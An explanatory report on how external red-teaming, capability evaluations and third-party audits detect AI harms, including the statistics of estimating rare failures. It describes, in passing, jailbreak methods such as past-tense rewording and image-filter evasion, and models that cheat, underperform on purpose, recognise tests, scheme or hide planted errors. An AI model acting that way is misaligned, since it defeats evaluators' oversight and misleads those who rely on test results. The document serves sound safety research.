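# How well external red-teaming and third-party testing detect different kinds of AI harm

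## What external testing is and who does it

External testing of an AI model is testing by people outside the company that built it. Most of it concerns large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and much of it takes place in the last weeks before a new model's release. Testers look for ways the model could do harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen, giving dangerous advice to a person in crisis, treating one group of people worse than another, or acting against its operators' instructions. A developer that learns of such a problem in time can strengthen the model's protections, restrict who may use it, or hold back its release. Testers find some of these harms easily, but others appear only after release, when many people use the model for purposes nobody tested.

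### The kinds of test

People in the field use the names of the tests loosely, and "red-teaming" most loosely of all. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, counted scientists' assessments of a model's laboratory knowledge as red-teaming. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) restricted the word to attacks on particular safeguards and gave the scientists' work a name of its own, "subject-matter expert probing". Five terms, in fairly standard senses, cover most of what testers do:

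- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves harmfully. Outside testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, for instance, got past the block on sexual images by asking for innocent things that look similar.
- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a common form in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
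- A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do unprompted, as opposed to what it can do. A tester might give the model a bookkeeping job, plant an error in the accounts, and record whether the model reports the error or hides it.
- A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get prohibited help from a protected model. AISI's testers broke through the safeguards of every model they tried, but the work took 40 times longer than it had with earlier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).
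- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the AI. One group of novices might plan a laboratory procedure with a chatbot's help while another group has only a search engine.

### Insiders, invited outsiders and independent outsiders

A developer's own staff usually test a model first. They also generally make the first decisions about what outsiders should examine, since they know how the model was made and have seen its early results. Invited outsiders sign confidentiality agreements in return for access to a model before its public release, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Independent outsiders have no agreement with the developer and work with what is publicly available.

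The list in METR's *Evaluation reports* shows which evaluations involved the developer. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, labels its reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 "Partnership", and its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". The word "independent" can mislead, because both companies and testers use it for invited work. METR (2026) called its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol independent. The evaluators did not work for OpenAI, but they were invited, and METR stated in the same post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

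Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for a company to invite outside testers. Outsiders may discover risks that nobody at the company had thought of, and they may find ways around protections that the company believed were sound. They also bring knowledge the staff lack, such as expertise in medicine, law or a region's politics. Their verdict carries more weight with the public because outsiders have less of a stake in the product.

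Two of the main testers are government bodies. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government and had examined more than 30 by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Among private organisations, METR is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

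Developers also hire individual specialists, such as biologists and security researchers, for a single round of testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can harm testers psychologically, because it involves thinking like an attacker and reading a lot of vile material. They also note that researchers who see a model early get an unfair head start on rivals.

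### Where the practice came from

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy and tries to defeat its own side's plans. People in computer security adopted it for the work of specialists who attack an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. AI developers then adopted both the term and the adversarial approach. OpenAI has brought in outside red teams for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

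The best-known early case is GPT-4, which experts tested in 2022 and early 2023, before its release in March 2023. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. The testers unexpectedly found that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI's staff then built further tests of whether a model could pass a disguised message to another model.

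Governments followed within months. Britain began building AISI's testing team in November 2023, and by February 2024 AISI reported that it had started testing models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates the American centre's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026. An executive order in June 2026 added a classified American assessment of models' hacking ability. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them.

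All this remains voluntary in both countries. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

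### A pre-release engagement, step by step

Engagements differ, but METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's account of its own methods give a fair picture of how one runs.

External testers first need access to the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a second, "railfree" version. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. AISI likewise asks for a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, because a refusal hides what the model could have answered. Which version testers should get depends on what they are trying to find out. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without protections shows the underlying risk but may reveal little about the product customers will use. Testers can examine the complete product once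 it is released, but by then the public also has access to it.

Next the testers choose their tests. METR used its standard suite of software tasks. AISI prepares its tests, and even a draft of the report, before the model arrives, because there is little time for quality checks between then and the release date. It plans its testing in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, the staff spend another week or two on manual tests. A large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

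The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers reword the instructions, give the model tools such as internet access, let it retry, train it further on similar tasks, or break its safeguards. AISI acknowledges that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. If testers tune the model or their methods on the same tasks they later score, the model looks more capable than it is, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

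Human experts judge the results, or a second AI model grades them against a marking scheme that experts wrote. The raw score may not show what a model can do, because the model may have cheated or underperformed on purpose. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review revealed many cases of cheating and helped the evaluators conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

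The findings go to the developer, whose staff decide how to respond. OpenAI's staff first check whether an existing policy covers each troubling example and, if none does, decide whether to write one. The developer then publishes a summary in the system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it. The testers may also publish a longer account of their own. OpenAI reviews such accounts in advance for confidentiality and accuracy, and its standard contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. There is a safety reason for some secrecy, since readers could use a published method to break a safeguard themselves.

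Some outside assessors review a developer's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, the worry was that a malicious user would retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI's staff did the retraining themselves, since few outsiders have the equipment, and asked the assessors to criticise the method. The company adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders who do run tests often get limited access, little information and little time.

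### What counts as detecting a harm

"The testers detected a harm" can mean that they showed it was possible, estimated how often it happens, or predicted its effect in the world. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o, OpenAI's first model to converse directly in speech, noticed that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. One recording is enough to prove that this can happen. To learn how often it happens, someone has to run many conversations and count the imitations, and OpenAI later built automated tests that check whether the model strays from its approved voices. Neither the recording nor the count shows how many people a fraudster could deceive with the imitation, or whether a fraudster would bother to use it when other voice-cloning tools exist.

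Each kind of test suits some of these purposes better than others. Red-teaming is good at showing what is possible but poor at estimating how often it happens; AISI notes that its experts usually try each scenario only once. Automated tests can run thousands of times, but they do not resemble ordinary use. Uplift studies come closest to measuring real-world effects, because they measure what people achieve with the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between asking "is the model capable?" and "is the model useful?" Even uplift studies measure usefulness only by proxy. Because researchers cannot carry out a real biological attack as a test, they measure something milder, such as the time volunteers need to write a plan, and infer from that whether a chatbot would help an attacker.

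One of the two kinds of error testers can make is to miss a harm that the model can cause. This can happen because nobody tried the right request, the testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Testers can also miss harms by covering too few areas. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area doesn't mean the model would score low in others. And as models become more expert, fewer people know enough to recognise a dangerous answer.

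A false alarm is the opposite error, a warning about a harm that does not occur in practice. A model may correctly answer hard questions about viruses when people could find the same answers with a web search. The test questions may also have been in its training data, which inflates its score. Either error can arise after testing ends, because developers keep changing models that are already in use.

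A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed problem, because a second team can repeat a reported failure and check whether it is real and whether it matters. When testers report no failures, the second team has no specific finding to check and can only hope that they looked in the right places. After its first year of work, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. It claimed only that they provide a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses and give companies an incentive to do better.

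Later evidence supports that caution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Test scores often overstate a model's practical usefulness because real work is more complicated than test questions, but tests can also miss dangerous abilities.

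One problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly and still be unable to do the task the question represents. Another problem is that nobody can foresee every way a model will be used. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it.

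Bengio and colleagues also cite two studies of models that behaved badly despite good test scores. In one, medical models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. In the other, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only once a model is in use. The second study supports that conclusion only weakly, because the researchers found the errors in a controlled experiment, and a tester who thought to look for them could have found them before release.

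## What makes a harm testable before release

A harm is testable to the extent that a test before release can show whether it will occur and how much of it there will be. This depends on the kind of harm as well as on the tester's skill and budget. Some harms arise only after many people have used a system for months or years, so even a tester who knew exactly what to look for would miss them.

The seven conditions below combine points from several works, mainly four, and no single publication lists them all. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes when red-teaming works and when it doesn't. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends evaluation to the people and institutions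 around a model. The comparison with medicine comes from *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Some of the points about unpredictable behaviour come from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace.

### The conditions

1. Testers can stage the harmful event, or something close to it, without hurting anyone. At the DEFCON security conference in August 2023, participants tried to make language models reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand of their submissions succeeded. Nobody can stage a nationwide loss of trust in the news.

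2. People can agree on whether an attempt succeeded. A model either reveals the card number or it doesn't. Friedler and colleagues contrast this with a test for "fairness", where testers who lack a precise and widely accepted definition will end up debating whether a result was really unfair.

3. The harm depends mostly on the model, and little on users and institutions. When an image generator reproduces a private photograph from its training data, the person in the photograph has lost some privacy as soon as the picture appears. When a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the outcome depends on whether a nurse or pharmacist checks it, which varies from one hospital to the next.

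4. The harm appears quickly. A round of testing usually lasts days or weeks. One hypothesis about loneliness is that overuse of technology makes people feel isolated only after frequent exposure, and in the periods between sessions. A single session in a laboratory could not confirm or refute that.

5. The harm is frequent enough to show up in a sample. A database of reports from people already vaccinated helped doctors discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. In the same way, a chatbot failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would almost certainly escape a test of a few hundred, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a product with ten million daily conversations.

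6. There is an agreed baseline and an agreed threshold. The baseline is what would happen without the model, and the threshold is the result at which somebody has to act. Suppose a chatbot answers one election question in twenty wrongly. That figure means little until someone has measured how often voters' usual sources are wrong and decided what error rate is acceptable.

7. The model behaves in the test as it will in use. A model that recognises a staged bookkeeping job as a test might report the planted error, then hide a similar error from a real employer. Behaviour can also change for more ordinary reasons. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that some capabilities may appear only in deployment, and that several AI systems working together can behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying each one alone.

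Meeting one condition can make a test worse in other respects. To make success easy to check, the DEFCON organisers fixed 21 challenges in advance. One challenge was to get a model to assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable", and the organisers had to spell out that the word could mean general importance, deservingness of human rights, or moral worth. Judges were able to rule on the submissions and accepted about half. But fixed challenges leave no room for discovering unforeseen problems, and some of the more than 2,200 participants thought the event therefore did not count as red-teaming.

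The sixth condition calls for a political decision as well as a technical one. Weidinger and colleagues note that every evaluation ends with a judgement against some norm, such as "fair" or "safe enough", so people must still choose between values even when the measurement is perfect. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts gave their views on 98 statements about who should make such choices and how. They generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as one for examining a system more closely and another for pausing its development.

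Testers can sometimes make up for an unmet condition by spending more. A larger sample catches rarer failures, and a study that follows volunteers for six months can catch failures that take longer to appear. But testers cannot watch a school system adapt to a product its pupils cannot yet use, whatever their budget. So when a harm goes undetected, it matters which condition was unmet. If the obstacle was sample size or time, the test was possible, but those in a position to run it chose not to or could not afford it.

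### Measuring the right thing

A test can meet all of these conditions and still lack construct validity because it measures the wrong thing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* describes an algorithm that chose which patients should get additional support by predicting their future health care costs instead of their medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs correctly would have rated it well.

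Tests of language models have similar faults. Researchers found that scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, so a model may do well partly because it has seen the numbers before. Another test was meant to measure harmful stereotypes by checking which words a model associates with each other, but some of its word pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

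Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers often build tests for a broad concept, such as "stereotyping", without first specifying what they mean by it and what observable evidence would count. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, defined the concept only in broad terms, so the paid workers who helped create them had to rely on their own understanding of, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype.

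Social scientists have more than fifty years' experience of measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias, and Wallach and colleagues borrow a four-level framework from them. Their running example is text that demeans social groups:

- The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition. The testers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list the language patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease.
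- The measurement instruments are the practical tools for counting those patterns, including instructions for the people who read and label the model's outputs.
- The measurements are the resulting numbers for a particular set of outputs.

The testers then have to check whether the scores measure what they intended. Members of the chosen groups might object that the list omits common slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The testers can also compare their results with a measure of general hostility. If the two are nearly identical, the test is probably detecting hostility of any kind, whether or not it demeans a group. Another check is to compare the scores with what is already known about demeaning text. If it is a common cause of user complaints, high scores should go with complaints.

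An explicit definition is especially useful to outsiders, because a disability organisation, for example, can dispute a written list of patterns more easily than a definition that exists only in the scoring software. The method does not guarantee agreement. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid a test must be, and they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high. The work of defining a harm also varies a great deal. Testers hardly need to define "the model revealed the card number", but they could spend months defining "the model demeans older people" before running any tests.

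### Three layers of evaluation

Even a valid test of a model's output does not cover the people who read it. In their 2023 framework, Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the model's context than the last, and use misinformation as an example.

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. Testers at this layer might ask a chatbot thousands of factual questions and count the false answers. This would measure how often the chatbot is wrong, but not whether anyone believes its false answers.

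The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system. Whether a false answer deceives someone depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the product clearly labels its text as machine-made. Researchers can study this by running experiments with volunteers, observing how people try to use a product, or monitoring use after release. Some effects need studies that follow the same people over time.

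The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Widespread misinformation might erode trust in shared media, but that also depends on how people in a country share information and whether it has fact-checking institutions. The methods available for evaluating this layer are pilot studies and staged releases, impact assessments after the fact, and forecasts or simulations. An effect can also be too small to notice in any one conversation and become visible only across a whole population.

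Evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence. Adversarial testing, for example, measures a capability, but it can also show how hard it is for a person to use a model maliciously, which belongs to the human interaction layer.

The framework helps separate the harms that outsiders cannot test before release from those they have neglected. Outsiders can do almost all of the capability testing before release. They can also test much of human interaction, since volunteers can use an unreleased model under controlled conditions. For systemic impact, they have mostly forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies. Yet by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of human interaction, and fewer than 10% considered broader context, according to a count cited by Weidinger and colleagues (2025). The 2023 review had found the same clustering,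 and also that three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text, four evaluations dealt with audio, and none dealt with video. The reviewers suggested that this was because text models had spread first and attracted more research; they did not think harm was less likely in audio or video. These counts are three years old, but they show that researchers had neglected harms they could have tested.

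### Collingridge's dilemma

Systemic effects may be hard to reverse by the time they appear. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

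*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that people and institutions adjust their behavior around a new technology as they gain experience with it. That experience reveals which controls would be desirable, but it also creates groups that have an interest in keeping the technology as it is and obstruct those controls.

Testing before release is an attempt to gain some of that knowledge while change is still easy, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that finding a risk early allows cheaper and more thorough remedies. In AI, Collingridge's dilemma applies most strongly to the social effects that testers find hardest to study in advance. A developer that finds a chatbot giving bad medical advice can retrain it within weeks, even after release, if the model runs on the developer's own computers. But if a profession has stopped training juniors because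 a chatbot does their work, retraining the chatbot will not replace the juniors who were never trained.

Other industries have ways to limit the dilemma, though they have not solved it. Drug companies test in stages, starting with experiments that put no patients at risk. Once a drug is on sale, health providers report side effects to regulators. Some reports of this kind improve later tests. After a database of medical device failures showed that some devices worked less well for certain racial groups, American officials issued guidance on including those groups in earlier trials.

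### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether testing a model by itself can establish anything about safety, since harm depends so much on circumstances. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety makes sense only once someone has specified where and how people will use the model.

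Narayanan and Kapoor begin with phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because an attacker can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A test of whether a model refuses to write falsehoods would miss this use.

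Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that red-teamers should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can build defences such as better email scanners. They also want red-teamers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and to stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. They argue that outsiders should lead the work, since a developer has little to gain from building the strongest possible attack with its own product and then admitting that the attack works.

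Friedler and colleagues had reached a compatible view the year before, after attending the DEFCON event and interviewing people involved in red-teaming. They found that red-teaming was good at exposing specific technical vulnerabilities but poor at assessing harms that arise when people use AI in social settings. They warned against treating it as a seal of approval, since testers learn only about the inputs they try, and recommended combining it with impact assessments, public consultation and regulation.

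McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which they call "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", concerned with things a model might do in any setting, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

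In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe agreed with a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected their blanket conclusion. He argued that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the setting, and that it takes skill and careful thought to tell which.

Much of this disagreement is about where to put defences. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest on how much testers can learn from the model alone, which is what matters for detection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and that studying models makes sense for harms from relying on wrong answers. Their proposal for early warning also assumes that a model's abilities can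 be alarming in themselves. They give the example of an AI system that could scan social media profiles, write a phishing email, take over an account, steal information and hide the traces.

That example shows where their main argument is weakest. The phishing case supports the argument because a human attacker does the malicious part outside the model's context. An AI agent that carries out every step of an attack has the whole attack in its context, and its success depends much less on the user's skill. The more of the work a model can do alone, the more testers can learn about the danger from its abilities, though they would still have to find out whether real targets' defences would stop it.

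### What experts expect of outside audits

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures for reducing AI risks in four areas. One measure was a third-party audit before deployment, which the paper describes as an independent safety assessment by auditors with appropriate access to the model. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the area, agreed that such audits would effectively reduce risk, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The table compares audits with the reporting of safety incidents and security threats, which does not depend on finding problems before release.

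| Area of risk | Agree that third-party audits would reduce it | Agree that incident reporting would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 87% | 91% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 79% | 91% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 79% | 70% |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 62% | 72% |

The experts' confidence in audits was highest for weapons, where testers can examine a model's knowledge directly, and 25 percentage points lower for democratic processes, the lowest-rated area, where the harm depends on voters, media and institutions. This pattern fits the conditions for testability, but most of the gap may reflect pessimism about protecting democracy by any means, since confidence in incident reporting was also 19 points lower for democratic processes than for weapons. Bias is the only area where the experts had more confidence in audits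 than in incident reporting, perhaps because testers can systematically compare how a model treats different groups, while a person who suffers discrimination may never learn of it.

The survey asked whether audits would reduce risk, not whether they would detect it. An audit might reduce risk without finding anything, if a developer takes more care because it expects one, or it might find a danger that the developer then ignores. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would supervise it. Current testing in Britain and the United States is voluntary, so the percentages apply to a better system than the existing one. Even under those assumptions, some respondents doubted that audits would do much about complex or long-term risks. Only 7.9% of the sample came from industry.

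## Finding that a failure exists, and estimating how often it happens

Red-teamers choose hostile and unusual prompts, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. To estimate that rate, testers have to sample conversations at random from ordinary use, or from something close to it, and count the failures. This gives a fair estimate, but nearly all the sampled conversations will be harmless, and the sample will probably miss a rare failure.

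OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how several models responded to a fixed set of hostile requests about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had used attacking models to write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and it ran the test without the other safeguards that protect the product. The result is good evidence that Astra resists such attacks better, but it doesn't show how often either model fails in daily use.

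### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n independent tests and see no failure. If each test has a probability p of showing the failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat that as the highest rate still compatible with the tests:

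(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean tests the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

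The failure in the earlier example occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, so a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily. A team that runs 1,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. A team that finds nothing can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

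A person reading 200 conversations a day would need 1,500 working days to read 300,000, so testers use a second AI model to grade most of them. If that model detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### When the arithmetic misleads

The rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. A tester who writes single questions in English could run a million tests without finding a failure that appears only in long conversations in Tamil. The calculation would still produce a reassuringly small number, but it would apply only to single questions in English.

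It also assumes that the tests are independent, but failures tend to cluster. If the 300,000 tests consist of 300 prompts, each run 1,000 times, and the failure depends entirely on the prompt, the testers have in effect run 300 tests, and their upper bound is 1% instead of 1 in 100,000. Clustering also matters after release, when a thousand failures a day might be spread over all users or fall mostly on one group, such as people in distress.

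The rule doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs and adapt them to the model's responses. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts looks safe in a test of ordinary size. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer. So for deliberate misuse, the useful measure is how much work an attacker would have to do.

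### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a small sample by measuring near misses. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The paper calls the chance of this the prompt's "elicitation probability". A test that produces no harmful answers still gives a probability for every prompt, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

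The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If Q is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is log(1/n) = aQ + b.
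4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, read off the score of the worst one, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, one of which produces such a line.

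To test the forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened across 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. For the single worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts in their main experiment were that close. The average error for those forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, which suggests that a minority missed by far more than tenfold. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of the top ten had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than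 overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

That experiment measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each prompt and checked them for a telltale word. Its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues also tested whether giving a model different job descriptions would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were accurate too, though they caution that such answers may not match the model's behaviour in open-ended work.

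These results come from favourable conditions. The small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, the larger sets were at most a thousand times bigger, and none of the simulated attackers learned from their failures. A widely used model, by contrast, answers billions of prompts, and its users change what they ask as they discover what it can do. The less expensive version of the method also requires the model's internal probabilities, and outside testers who cannot see them have to pay for hundreds of answers to every prompt.

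Several groups worked on estimating the frequency of rare failures in 2026, mostly by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more harmful, collected failures from the altered version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled from the original model in stages, shifting the computing budget towards unfinished answers that seemed likely to end in the failure. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

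These methods can give very inaccurate estimates when the failures they provoke differ from those that occur naturally. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests on programming tasks with a budget of 1,024 checked samples. Where the provoked failures had least in common with the natural ones, the weighted estimates fell far below the true count. Sometimes they were far above it, because a rare failure that appeared only once dominated the estimate. Such methods are also hard to compare because some return an estimate of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that can handle those cases.

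### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has worked on a different weakness, the gap between test prompts and real ones. Its researchers use a method they call deployment simulation, in which they take past conversations with an older model, have the unreleased model continue them, and count the failures. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 types of undesirable behaviour so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

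The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the simulation's typical estimate of how often a failure occurs was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations. If a failure really occurred 10 times in 100,000 conversations, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst estimates were off by about a factor of ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, the standard kind of safety test, correctly predicted the direction of change in ordinary use only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

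The method is hard to use with agents, because a model that edits files or calls other services responds to what it finds there, and researchers can't easily recreate the state of those systems. OpenAI has still used it for coding agents, simulating GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, on 50,319 internal coding tasks. Its staff flagged 42 cases of misbehaviour at severity level 3, a rate of 0.083%, and none at level 4. By the rule of three, level-4 misbehaviour could still occur as often as about once in 17,000 such tasks. OpenAI warns against reading the figures as a measure of safety for customers, whose work differs from that of its own staff.

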